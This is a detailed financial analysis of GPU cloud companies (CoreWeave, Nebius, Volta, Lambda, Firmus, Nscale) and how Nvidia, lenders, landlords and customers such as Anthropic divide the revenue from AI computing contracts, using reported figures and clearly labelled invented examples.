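Of every $100 that customers paid CoreWeave in the second quarter, $48 went on operating costs and $54 on depreciation, so it was $2 short before it paid $25 in interest. Two other figures in its accounts make it look very profitable because they leave out most or all of the depreciation on its chips, the main thing a GPU cloud buys. Its gross margin was 66%, after subtracting only the $879 million listed as "cost of revenue", which is mostly the rent, electricity and staff of its data centres. Most of the chips' depreciation falls under "technology and infrastructure", a separate line of $1,507 million. Adjusted EBITDA, a popular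 measure that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and employees' share awards, was 59% of revenue.

CoreWeave's depreciation charge depends on how long the company expects its chips to last. CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years, while Nebius uses five. Assuming all the depreciation comes from computing equipment, a five-year life would raise CoreWeave's third-quarter charge by about $380 million and turn its $207 million operating profit into a loss of about $170 million. An eight-year life would raise the operating profit to about $680 million, still less than the quarter's interest.

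Between the second and third quarters, CoreWeave's operating result improved by $256 million, but its interest bill rose by $206 million, offsetting most of the gain. The Business Times' *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges* puts CoreWeave's debt at $46.9 billion at the end of September. Reported debt totals vary because some include leases. CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts* gives more than $50 billion for June, when the balance sheet had about $35 billion of loans and bonds and $16.5 billion of lease obligations.

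CoreWeave's operating margin is recovering. Excluding employees' share awards and a few smaller items, it was 16% in the third quarter of 2025, 1% in the first quarter of 2026, 5% in the second and 10% in the third. The company's full-year forecast implies 16–17% in the fourth quarter. That would approach the 20% that Altimeter's Clark Tang says GPU clouds will accept, but CoreWeave also expects to owe $1.05–1.15 billion of interest that quarter, more than a fifth of its revenue.

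### Nebius's accounts

Nebius is smaller and growing faster. Its revenue rose from $582.3 million in the second quarter to $980.8 million in the third, and its adjusted EBITDA rose from $236.2 million to $465.8 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026). Third-quarter adjusted EBITDA was 47% of revenue, but after depreciation, interest and other items, Nebius had a net loss of $37.5 million.

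Nebius's second-quarter results show how much depreciation matters. A secondary report from August put the company's gross margin at up to 77%, depreciation at $260 million and the operating loss at $176 million. Subtracting depreciation would cut the gross margin to about 32%. The reported loss is plausible but hard to check. Adjusted EBITDA minus depreciation gives a loss of $24 million, so the remaining $152 million would have to come from share awards and other costs that adjusted EBITDA excludes.

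Nebius's net result can also overstate what it earns from renting out chips. Infobae reports a net profit of $393.3 million for the first nine months of 2026. Since Nebius made a loss in the third quarter, it must have made a profit of about $431 million in the first half, on revenue of only $981 million. That profit is unlikely to have come from renting out chips, because Nebius had an operating loss in the second quarter. Gains on investments are the likelier source, since Nebius also owns stakes in other technology companies.

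The company expects to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). It forecasts revenue of about $3 billion for 2026 and $12–13 billion for 2027, and plans to spend $27 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and $40–45 billion in 2027.

### Prepayments and chip-backed loans

Neither company could pay for that much equipment from its own profits. Much of the money comes from customers who pay before they receive any computing time. On the balance sheet, such a prepayment is a debt that the company repays in service instead of cash. At the end of June, CoreWeave had received $9.7 billion for services it had not yet delivered, nearly twice its shareholders' equity of $5.0 billion. It expected another $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months of its November results.

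In the second quarter, prepayments to Nebius covered 50–60% of the investment needed for the contracts concerned. In the third, they covered more than 100%, including building and networking costs, and customers also accepted higher prices and longer terms, according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026). The percentage covers only contracts that met the company's criteria. A customer who pays early is in effect lending money to the supplier and would normally expect a discount, so customers who paid early and at higher prices must have had few alternatives.

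The rest comes largely from loans secured on the chips and on the contracts to rent them out. CoreWeave uses delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit a sum at the start and the company draws it as the machines arrive. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines seven of these agreements. Customers' payments go into an account for each deal, and that deal's lenders take what they are owed before the parent company receives anything. CoreWeave says the loans can finance 70–100% of a project.

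How much a lender will advance depends on the customer. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes an earlier loan that covered 90% of the cost for one class of contract, reportedly with Microsoft, and 75% for another, reportedly with OpenAI. In an invented example, a GPU cloud borrows at 7.25% and spends $1 billion on machines for a five-year contract that brings in $260 million a year after running costs. If lenders advance 90%, the repayments are about $221 million a year. Shareholders put in $100 million and get $39 million a year, a return of about 27%. If lenders advance 75%, shareholders put in $250 million and get $76 million a year, a return of about 16%. The larger loan is also riskier, because with it a 15% fall in income after running costs would leave shareholders with nothing.

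Prepayments and loans partly replace each other. Where the loan terms are public, lenders value a contract after subtracting what the customer has already paid, since that money can't also repay the loan. The customer's remaining payments depend on CoreWeave delivering on time, but in at least one loan agreement the repayment schedule stays the same even if the contract weakens.

The parent company is left with the other obligations, including its ordinary bonds and credit from equipment suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43–62% of the principal due in 2027 sits outside the deal loans. Investors regard this debt as far riskier than the deal loans. In November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2030 yielded about 15%, while it was offering lenders 7–7.5% on a new loan that Bloomberg reported was backed by chips and a contract with Meta. CoreWeave would have to pay something like 15% on new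 bonds, though it doesn't pay that on the bonds it has already sold. It has said it won't issue new bonds at those yields.

Agrawal says the company needs less than $5 billion of new money at the parent level to deliver its existing contracts for 2027. This estimate excludes new contracts, which could lower it if they came with large prepayments.

### Where the surplus goes

Nvidia gets its share first, when the cloud company buys the chips. If Nvidia received half of what CoreWeave paid for the assets it is now depreciating, and earned its current gross margin of about 75% on those sales, then about $520 million of CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue went to cover Nvidia's gross profit. If Nvidia received 70%, the figure is about $730 million. Part of that gross profit pays for Nvidia's research. CoreWeave's interest expense was in the same range, at $640 million, and its shareholders had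 a loss of $626 million.

The interest isn't all surplus either, since lenders would want some return even from a very safe borrower. Part of the interest above that return compensates lenders for the risks that keep some investors out of chip loans altogether. If the loans perform well, part of this extra interest will turn out to have been profit.

Some of the surplus also goes to customers who signed early at a fixed price, because they gain when the market price rises above it. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September. The short seller Jim Chanos calculated that it earned $9.2 million a year per megawatt of active power in the third quarter, down from a year earlier, and the company's own figures give about the same number. Nebius's new contracts in that quarter were worth more than $25 million per megawatt-year. The comparison is rough, because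 the two companies may not measure megawatts in the same way and CoreWeave's figure includes old chips. But a gap that wide suggests that many of CoreWeave's customers are paying well below the current price.

Shareholders are waiting to see what happens after the first contracts end. finanzen.at's *CoreWeave* (2026) gives the optimistic argument that the first contract repays the debt on the machines and CoreWeave then owns them outright. Agrawal expects about 130,000 GPUs to come up for renewal in 2027, worth roughly $4 billion a year at current prices. That is about $3.50 per GPU-hour. After running costs of 60 cents per GPU-hour, as in the earlier example, about $3.3 billion a year would remain, nearly as much as CoreWeave's annual interest at the third-quarter rate. But some of those chips will still be depreciating, and current prices may not last until the renewals.

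### Is favoured access worth having?

These accounts seem to be bad evidence that access to Nvidia's chips is valuable. CoreWeave has had that access for longer than almost any other GPU cloud and has never made a profit. Chanos puts its pre-tax return on invested capital at 2–3%, well below what it pays to borrow.

The company's defenders reply, with some justification, that fast growth hides the profit. In the invented example, the machines bring in $260 million in the first year, but $200 million of depreciation and $65 million of interest leave a loss of $5 million. By the fifth year most of the loan is repaid and the interest is only $15 million, so the same machines on the same contract make a profit of $45 million. CoreWeave doubled its active power in the first nine months of 2026, so a large part of its equipment is in its first year. It also pays interest on equipment that has not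 yet earned anything, and late in the year it had about $9 billion of infrastructure under construction.

Going by the same example, if CoreWeave stopped growing and had loans of every age, it would owe on average about 63% of what it originally borrowed. Reducing its interest in proportion would bring it to about $530 million for the third quarter, still more than its adjusted operating profit of $379 million. For the fourth quarter, the reduced interest would be $660–725 million and its forecasts imply an adjusted operating profit of about $750–850 million, which is close to break-even once share awards are included. So growth can explain most of the loss, but I don't see a large profit on CoreWeave's current contracts even without it.

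New contracts provide stronger evidence. Nebius estimates that revenue from its latest deals of one to three years will equal the investment in 19 months, down from 22. At $25 million per megawatt-year, that implies an investment of about $40 million per megawatt. Under the cost formula, with a 10% cost of capital and five years of use, this comes to $10.6 million a year. CoreWeave's operating costs, excluding depreciation, add about $3.9 million, so the owner keeps about $10.5 million of the $25 million. If the machines were worthless after three years, the owner would still keep about $5 million. These are management's figures for a selected group of contracts, some of them for only a year. Even so, access to chips and a finished building in late 2026 seems to have been very valuable.

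CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said it could sell all its capacity immediately but was holding some back, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Prices for its older Hopper and Ampere chips have risen by 30–50%, though Gulf News measures the increase from the previous quarter and MarketBeat from the original contracts. MarketBeat's comparison is consistent with the Hopper renewals that Kress described.

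Agrawal says GPU clouds' new contracts carry margins 5–10 percentage points higher than comparable old ones, because rents have risen faster than the cost of hardware and borrowing. Nvidia could take some of that gain by raising chip prices, and lenders could take some by charging higher interest rates.

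## Volta, Bitdeer and Anthropic: a $10 billion contract through a new company

On August 4, 2026, the start-up Volta Infra Holdings announced a contract under which an AI developer, reportedly Anthropic, will pay it $10 billion over six years to use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems in Tydal, Norway. Volta was then seven months old and did not own the building. The customer's payments, the rent for the building and the loan for the chips are all at least partly public, so it is easier to see how one customer's money is divided here than at CoreWeave or Nebius, which report many contracts together.

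### Who does what, and who has confirmed it

Ricard Boada and Sofia Gumuzio, former executives of the asset manager Brookfield, founded Volta in January 2026. Volta is a GPU cloud that borrows the money for its chips, rents the building and sells the computing time. The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation* calls its pitch "a financing problem dressed as a cloud company". Volta's landlord in Tydal is Bitdeer, a Singapore-based bitcoin miner that is converting some of its sites to AI, and its technology provider is Dell.

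Volta raised $300 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion. According to Verdict's *Volta secures $10bn AI lab partnership, $5bn infrastructure programme*, Andreessen Horowitz and Altimeter led the investment, and Nvidia and the family office of Dell founder Michael Dell took part. Nvidia's contribution must have been only part of the $300 million, far less than Volta will spend on Nvidia's chips. Volta also announced a $5 billion programme with the Spanish asset manager Azora to finance data centres without issuing new Volta shares.

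Volta announced the contract's value, length and location. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic, and Bloomberg's report appears in The Business Times as *Anthropic inks US$10 billion computing deal with new cloud startup*. Boada would not name the customer. Anthropic and Bitdeer declined to comment, and Reuters could not verify the report. Wowtale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) notes that The Times also linked Anthropic to the project.

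The companies have not disclosed how much of the $10 billion Anthropic will spend at Tydal, as The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* points out. Volta presented the money and the site as one project, so the calculations below assign the full $10 billion to Tydal. If a fifth of the computing came from elsewhere, the price per megawatt at Tydal would be a fifth lower.

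### Bitdeer's rent

Volta's announcement gives the capacity as 133 megawatts, which is the power for the whole site, including cooling. Bitdeer's lease covers the 121 megawatts that go to the computing equipment. In its second-quarter results, Bitdeer (2026) lists the site's power as two phases of 66.5 megawatts each. Anthropic's contract is therefore worth $12.5 million a year per megawatt of site power, or $13.8 million a year per megawatt of computing power.

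Bitdeer expects about $4.7 billion in rent and service payments over 16 years, an average of $294 million a year. That average is $2.2 million per megawatt of site power, or about 18% of what Anthropic pays Volta each year. The payments start at about $233 million a year and rise by 3% annually, so they total $1.5 billion over the six years of Anthropic's contract, or 15% of the contract's value. Volta also reimburses Bitdeer for electricity.

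Volta can leave the lease without a fee after ten years. Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark, therefore counts only about $2.7 billion of the rent as firmly committed, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026). Adding up ten years of rent with the 3% increases gives the same total. About $1.2 billion of that falls due in the four years after Anthropic's contract ends. In *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, Stanciuc (2026) expected lenders to ask first about this gap between Anthropic's contract and Volta's lease commitment.

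Bitdeer estimates that it will keep 90% of the rent after the site's running costs, or about $264 million a year on average, before depreciation, interest and head-office costs. In August it still had about $500 million to spend on the site, which the first two and a half years of that income would cover. The $500 million excludes what Bitdeer had already spent there, so its full return is lower.

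As landlord, Bitdeer takes little of the risk that the chips lose value. Its main risk is that Volta stops paying rent. To protect against this, JPMorgan and another bank are expected to arrange $1.3 billion of letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if a client does not. The letters would cover about four and a half years of average rent, and Bitdeer can cancel the lease if Volta misses the deadlines for providing them.

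### The chips and the loan

In mid-October, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sold a $5 billion loan for the project. The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* reports that $3.7 billion of it will buy about 36,000 Nvidia GPUs and $1.3 billion will go towards lease payments to Bitdeer. The $3.7 billion comes to about $103,000 per GPU, presumably including its share of the servers and network, or $31 million per megawatt of computing power.

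The loan may not cover the full price of the hardware. If it covers only 70%, the low end of the usual range, the hardware costs $5.3 billion, or $44 million per megawatt. SemiAnalysis's estimate for the previous generation is $37.4 million per megawatt, which is between that price and the loan amount per megawatt.

The loan was expensive. It pays investors 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, and they bought it at 95 cents on the dollar, for a yield of more than 11%. A few weeks later CoreWeave was offering 7–7.5% on its own chip-backed loan. With the discount, a $5 billion loan raises $4.75 billion, and the $250 million difference is nearly as much as Volta had raised from all its shareholders.

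Volta had never borrowed in this market, and the loan had no credit rating. That made it hard to sell to funds that bundle corporate loans, which are the biggest buyers of such debt. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan, Goldman Curb Exposure on $5 Billion Volta AI Loan Sale* reports that the banks promised to provide the $1.3 billion even if investors didn't want it, but made no such promise for the $3.7 billion chip loan. The $1.3 billion equals the amount of the planned letters of credit, so Volta may be depositing some of it with the banks as security for those letters.

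This loan and the Azora programme are probably separate, though Stanciuc wondered in August whether they were the same $5 billion. Banks sold the loan for Tydal to outside investors, while Verdict describes Azora's money as meant for Volta's next sites.

### What might be left for Volta

The table divides Anthropic's $10 billion under three sets of assumptions. The hardware costs $3.7 billion in the low case, $4.6 billion in the middle case (if the loan covers 80%) and $5.3 billion in the high case. Whoever pays for it earns 11% and is repaid in equal instalments over six years. The $1.3 billion loan works the same way. Electricity costs $44 per megawatt-hour, Bitdeer's average across all its sites, and the site runs at full power. Other running costs are guesses of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million a year. The last is roughly what Volta would spend if its operating costs per megawatt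 matched CoreWeave's.

| Six-year totals, $ billion | Low costs | Middle | High costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Interest and other returns on the money | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Rent to Bitdeer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Electricity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Staff, maintenance and other costs | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **Left for Volta** | **2.1** | **0.5** | **−1.1** |

Volta could plausibly make a good profit or a loss. In the middle case its operating margin is about 30%. Clark Tang of Altimeter, one of Volta's main investors, says GPU clouds accept 20%. But the people who provide the money receive $2.5 billion of Volta's margin, five times what Volta keeps. Nvidia's gross profit is $1.7–2.4 billion, on the same assumptions as for CoreWeave's equipment.

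Volta's weak credit costs it more than it could plausibly save on rent. If Volta could borrow at 7.25%, the middle of the range CoreWeave was offering, it would keep $1.4 billion in the middle case instead of $0.5 billion. Advance payments from Anthropic would help in the same way, but their size, if there are any, is not public.

After six years, Volta will still own the GPUs and have four more years of rent to pay. To cover that rent, electricity and $100 million a year of other costs, each GPU would have to earn about $1.40 an hour with no idle time, compared with the roughly $5.30 Anthropic is paying. Companies can rent out old chips for a long time. In *The AI Compute Squeeze*, MBI Deep Dives (2026) quotes CoreWeave's statement that it had rented out A100 chips, a model from 2020, until 2029, but doubts that much follows from one such contract. Volta could also put newer chips in the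 building if it can borrow again.

This contract alone does not easily justify a $2.4 billion valuation in any of the three cases. Even in the low-cost case, the $2.1 billion would arrive over six years. Volta's investors are mostly paying for later projects, for which the company says it has more than a gigawatt of power in development.

### Meta's cheaper-looking contract with Nebius

In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay Nebius $12 billion over five years for capacity due in early 2027. Nebius has not published a price per megawatt, but MBI Deep Dives estimates it at $10–13 million a year. Anthropic's price of $12.5 million is near the top of that range, and its price per megawatt of computing power, $13.8 million, is slightly above it. It isn't clear which of these two measures the estimate uses.

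Anthropic signed about five months later, for the newest chips, after rental prices had risen sharply. Lenders have also been less comfortable with Anthropic's credit than with Meta's. These factors should have raised its price, so paying about the same as Meta looks like a good result. The contract's extra year probably helped keep the price down.

Nebius was charging far more for shorter commitments. It told investors in August that contracts of one to three years brought in $20–25 million per megawatt a year, and that it was negotiating deals of up to six months at a yearly rate of $40–50 million per megawatt. At the one-to-three-year rate, Tydal would earn $2.7–3.3 billion a year instead of $1.7 billion. Anthropic is therefore paying $1.0–1.7 billion a year less than its supplier could charge other customers for as long as those prices lasted.

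Volta probably had little choice. Lenders wanted 11% interest even with a six-year contract, so a company without a track record could hardly have borrowed $5 billion against one-year contracts. Much of the scarcity rent in this deal seems to have gone to the customer, in return for the six-year commitment that made the loan possible.

### What Anthropic got from Volta

Anthropic does not seem to have needed Volta for the chips. It already had a direct agreement with Nvidia, and the landlord, Bitdeer, could buy Nvidia's chips too, since Bitdeer (2026) describes its AI business as a preferred Nvidia Cloud Partner. It is unknown whether Nvidia's investment in Volta came with a promise of early Vera Rubin systems. If it did, that early access may have been worth a lot, since 36,000 GPUs would fill 500 of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets, while Bitdeer's next large project in Malaysia has 128 cabinets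 of an older model.

Bitdeer could in principle have rented its site to Anthropic directly or run the cloud service itself. Running the service would have been a big step, because Bitdeer's AI cloud had revenue of only $14.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, at a gross loss, while Tydal should bring Volta more than $400 million a quarter. Bitdeer was also losing money and had $1.8 billion of debt, so borrowing another $3.7 billion for chips would have been difficult.

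Volta got its software and some of its staff by buying Genesis Cloud, a European GPU cloud. Genesis had served more than 20,000 users since 2018, according to *Investing in Volta* by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has reason to praise Volta. That experience is useful, but serving thousands of small customers is different from keeping 36,000 connected GPUs working for one.

Volta itself emphasises finance. In the lease announcement, reported in w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026), Boada listed Volta's "capital formation capabilities" first among its contributions. But Anthropic could raise money without help. It had raised $65 billion from investors earlier in the year, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the data centres that Anthropic announced in late 2025. Anthropic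 could probably have borrowed for Tydal at less than 11%.

Volta took on obligations that Anthropic may not have wanted: the debt, at least ten years of rent, and the loss if the chips are worth little after six years. In the middle case, Anthropic would have saved about $0.5 billion by doing everything itself at the same financing cost, but it would then have owed the $1.2 billion of later rent. Paying Volta is reasonable on those terms. If Anthropic could have borrowed at 7.25%, it would have saved $1.4 billion, and Volta's service looks expensive unless it also saved time.

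Volta may well have saved its customer time. Bitdeer signed the lease in June, but The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site* reports that it would not take effect until several conditions outside Bitdeer's control were met, including arrangements with a customer and suppliers that Volta had to secure. Five weeks later the customer had signed, and Bitdeer was due to deliver the first half of the capacity by the end of the year. The customer, lenders and landlord each depended on the others' commitments, and Volta had arranged enough for each to commit, although the loan took until October. For a developer short of computing power, saving several months could be worth more than Volta's margin.

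### Doubts about the contract, and delivery so far

The technology critic Ed Zitron suspected that the contract might mainly give Volta a better story for raising money, and doubted that it would ever be carried out. His remarks are available only second-hand, in 钟 (2026), *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单*. The October loan counts against his suspicion, since lenders putting up $5 billion had strong reasons to examine the contract whose revenue was supposed to repay them. The loan is weaker evidence that the project will succeed, because its high interest rate shows that the lenders saw a real chance of losing money.

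Bitdeer's finances are a more specific concern. It spent $478 million on investments in the third quarter, and its cash fell from $496.3 million to $213.7 million, according to aktiencheck.de's *Bitdeer Aktie*. It had planned to borrow more to finish Tydal. A fall in bitcoin's price in early December made that harder, because Bitdeer sells almost all the bitcoin it mines to pay its bills.

On November 10, finance chief Michael Potter said construction at Tydal "remains on target", as quoted in The Block's *Bitdeer reports record Q3 revenue as net loss widens to $125.5 million* (2026). In early December the first half of the site was still due by the end of the month, and the second half by March 31, 2027. Each month that half the site is late would postpone about $69 million of Anthropic's payments to Volta, which will owe about $46 million a month in interest, at 11%, once it has drawn the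 whole loan.

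## Lambda, Nscale and Firmus: Nvidia as leaseholder and guarantor

Volta's lenders wanted more than 11% because they were relying on a new company and a single contract. Nvidia can borrow far more cheaply. It uses an average interest rate of 4.69% to value its own leases in its August filing. Nvidia has been using its credit to support GPU clouds that buy its chips. It has rented chips back from them, guaranteed their leases, leased a site that one of them uses and, since July 2026, promised to rent capacity they can't sell.

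### Renting back chips it had sold

In the summer of 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda, an American GPU cloud, for $1.3 billion over four years, or $3.71 per GPU-hour. The Information also reports a $200 million deal for another 8,000 chips, with no stated length. At the same hourly price, $200 million would pay for about nine months. Nvidia had already made a $1.3 billion deal of this kind with CoreWeave, according to Parekh.

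The price Nvidia pays looks generous, although the chip model is unknown. If each chip cost Lambda $50,000, including its share of the server and network, the cost formula gives $2.40 an hour, assuming a 10% cost of capital, running costs of 60 cents an hour and no resale value after four years. Lambda would then keep $1.31 per chip per hour, or about $115 million a year in total. Nvidia could have saved about $460 million over the four years by owning and running the same machines itself. That saving would disappear only if each chip cost Lambda about $86,000.

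Nvidia uses rented computing power for its own research, so the two contracts were useful to it. But they also made it Lambda's largest customer as Lambda was preparing to list its shares. Lambda could show lenders four years of income from a customer that was almost certain to pay. The contracts were weaker evidence for prospective shareholders, because a supplier's purchases are a poor guide to demand from other customers.

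### The Texas site

Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now also develops data centres, is building a campus called Beacon Point in Nueces County, Texas. In May 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced a 15-year lease on the first 352 megawatts to a tenant it did not name. In July the same tenant leased another 352 megawatts, bringing the total to 704 megawatts and $19.6 billion in rent, according to Hut 8. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia holds the lease, according to Financial Express.

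The rent averages $1.9 million per megawatt-year. Under the first lease, it rises by 3% a year and the tenant cannot terminate early for convenience, according to Particle.news' *Hut 8 Lands $9.8 Billion, 15-Year Lease for 352‑MW Texas AI Campus*. If the second lease has the same terms, Nvidia's rent for the campus starts at about $1.05 billion a year and reaches $1.6 billion in the fifteenth year. Nvidia also pays the operating expenses, taxes and insurance.

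The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* reports that the tenant can extend the first lease three times, by five years each. Hut 8 values the whole campus at $50.2 billion if the tenant uses every extension. Continuing the 3% increases for 30 years gives almost exactly that sum, so Nvidia seems to have fixed the price of leasing the site into the 2050s.

Lambda buys chips from Nvidia, one of its shareholders, and will install them at Beacon Point. It has sold the computing time to Anthropic for about $35 billion. It is unknown how long that contract lasts, how much rent Lambda pays Nvidia, or whether Nvidia gets a share of the site's revenue.

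Nvidia took the second half of the campus a few weeks before Anthropic signed, so Lambda probably occupies about 352 megawatts. Six years is a reasonable guess for the length of Anthropic's contract with Lambda, because Anthropic would then be paying $16.6 million per megawatt per year, close to the $16.3 million in the six-year contract it signed the same month with Nscale, another GPU cloud. A five-year contract would work out to $19.9 million and a seven-year contract to $14.2 million.

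On that guess, Nvidia pays Hut 8 about $3.4 billion for Lambda's half during the contract, or 10% of what Anthropic pays Lambda. In Norway, Volta pays Bitdeer 15% of its contract revenue in rent. If Lambda paid the same share, Nvidia could charge it 50% more than it pays Hut 8 and earn about $1.7 billion. Nvidia might instead pass the space on at cost to help Lambda win the customer.

When Anthropic's contract ends, nine years of rent on that half will remain, about $6.4 billion. Nvidia bears the risk on that rent in Texas unless Lambda has promised to rent the space for longer than Anthropic needs it. At Tydal, Volta bears the equivalent risk itself.

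Nvidia's profit on the chips makes this risk easier to accept. In its August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia put its revenue from Vera Rubin systems at about $40 billion per gigawatt of data centre. If Lambda installs those systems, filling 352 megawatts would bring Nvidia about $14 billion. At the 72–73% gross margin Nvidia expects for next year, its gross profit would be about $10 billion, slightly more than the 15-year rent for that half. Even if Lambda then failed and the space stood empty, Nvidia would roughly break even on the chips and the building together. With the older Blackwell systems, which bring in $25 billion per gigawatt, the gross profit would be only about $6.4 billion.

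That comparison assumes that Nvidia would not have sold the chips to anyone else, which is wrong during a shortage. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028, so a chip sold to Lambda is one that another customer does not get. In the short run, the lease mostly changes who buys the chips. Its longer-term value to Nvidia is control of a building designed for Nvidia systems. Nvidia faces competition for such buildings, since Google has backed debt for a nearby Hut 8 site that will house Google's chips for Anthropic.

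Kress told analysts on the August call that Nvidia owns no cloud and is a neutral partner to all the GPU clouds. But Nvidia now allocates some buildings as well as chips, and it is harder to stay neutral when it holds the lease on a site that only one of those clouds can use.

### The programme of July 2026

A lease or lease guarantee from Nvidia helps a GPU cloud provider get a building, but the provider must still finance the chips. A data-centre executive quoted by The Decoder said that if Nvidia instead promises to pay for unused computing capacity, both the building and the GPUs get financed. Nvidia announced a programme of this kind on July 1, 2026.

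The cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, largely with borrowed money. Nvidia commits to rent part of the capacity at a minimum price, typically for six years. Whenever another customer offers more, the cloud company can rent the capacity to that customer instead. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the revenue above the minimum. In financial terms, the cloud company has a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, and pays for it out of its income in good years.

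Nvidia's promise can replace the long-term hyperscaler contract that banks have usually wanted before financing GPUs. The cloud company can then rent to start-ups that want contracts of only one to three years, as Network World's *Nvidia’s next move?* (2026) explains. Kress said Nvidia gets paid twice, for the hardware and through its share of the rent. She expects that share to bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term.

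Sharon AI and Firmus were the first two companies to join. Sharon AI plans to install up to 40,000 GB300 chips. Firmus, an Australian company, is building a 360-megawatt campus on the Indonesian island of Batam for as many as 170,000 GPUs, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model*. Parekh puts the price of Firmus's server racks at about $15 billion, or $88,000 per GPU. At that price, Sharon AI's full order would cost about $3.5 billion.

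The programme does not seem to have spread far by the autumn. GDT, an American reseller that installs AI servers, has about 20 GPU clouds as customers. GDT executive Chris Kapusta said in *GDT Exec* (Martin, 2026) that Nvidia had bought shares in about a quarter of them, and that none had one of the new guarantees, though a couple were in very early talks.

Financial Express reported in August that Nvidia had paused parts of the programme, without specifying which. By October Nvidia was offering support for shorter periods in exchange for a smaller share of revenue. Its commitments to GPU clouds fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Nvidia may have been retreating, but the total also falls when a cloud finds another customer for capacity that Nvidia had promised to rent.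 Kress said in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support, and that its guarantees take effect only if the partner builds and delivers the computing capacity.

### If rental prices halve

An invented example shows how the programme divides gains and losses. A GPU cloud has 10,000 chips, all rented out on short contracts at $4.00 per GPU-hour. Running costs and loan repayments come to $2.30 per GPU-hour. Nvidia guarantees $2.50 per GPU-hour on all the chips and takes 30% of any revenue above that. Then the market price falls to $2.00 per GPU-hour.

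| $ million a year | Price of $4.00 | Price of $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company without Nvidia's guarantee | 149 | −26 |
| Cloud company with the guarantee | 110 | 18 |
| Nvidia, if it can use or resell the capacity at the market price | 39 | −44 |
| Nvidia, if it has no use for the capacity | 39 | −219 |

The cloud company gives up $39 million in a good year to avoid a $26 million loss in a bad one, but it might not have got the loan without the guarantee. Its lenders gain the most security, because the guarantee ensures they are paid in full in a bad year, when the borrower can't cover its repayments. When the market price falls, customers on short contracts pay less with or without the guarantee, while customers on long fixed-price contracts keep paying the old rate.

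If Nvidia can resell the capacity, its revenue share covers its losses as long as the chance of such a fall in any year is below about 47%. If the capacity would go unused, the chance has to be below about 15%. Nvidia also profits from selling the chips. If they cost the cloud company $50,000 each and Nvidia receives 70% of that, its gross profit at a 75% margin is about $263 million. Losses of $44 million a year would use that up in six years. If the capacity went unused, the profit would be gone early in the second year.

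Nvidia's guarantee also gives less protection if it covers only part of the capacity, as Kress described. With half the chips covered, the cloud company in the example would receive an average of $2.25 an hour after the fall and lose about $4 million a year.

Nvidia is badly placed to insure against a general fall in rents, because the same fall would reduce orders for new chips. It would have to pay on its guarantees just as its main business weakened. An ordinary insurer would try to avoid customers who would all claim at once, at a time when its other income was also falling.

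### Firmus still needs shareholders

Even with Nvidia's guarantee, Firmus still had to raise the part of the cost that lenders wouldn't finance. If lenders finance the usual 70–80% of the hardware, a company buying $15 billion of racks has to find $3.0–4.5 billion elsewhere. Firmus tried to raise as much as $5.5 billion by listing its shares in Australia at a valuation of about $30 billion. It dropped the plan in October 2026, more than three months after Nvidia had agreed to support the purchase.

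John Pearce, who runs the investments of a large Australian pension fund, said Firmus had a compelling story but not "a compelling valuation" (Dina, 2026, in *Huang*). Nvidia's promise to rent unsold GPUs did not remove his objection to the share price. The promise protects lenders first. Shareholders get what is left, which Nvidia's revenue share reduces in good years.

Nvidia was then in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus, according to Parekh, while Firmus was trying to raise at least $2 billion privately. Nvidia had already taken part in Firmus's last three funding rounds. If the talks succeed, Nvidia will have sold Firmus its chips, promised to rent any that stand idle and provided some of the equity that lenders require. Nvidia would then bear much of the risk that a GPU cloud's shareholders and customers usually bear.

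### Nscale's $45 billion contract

Nscale, a British GPU cloud, has the kind of customer contract that Firmus's lenders would like. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts at Monarch, a campus in West Virginia. The campus will generate its own electricity with gas turbines, and its Vera Rubin systems should start running in late 2027.

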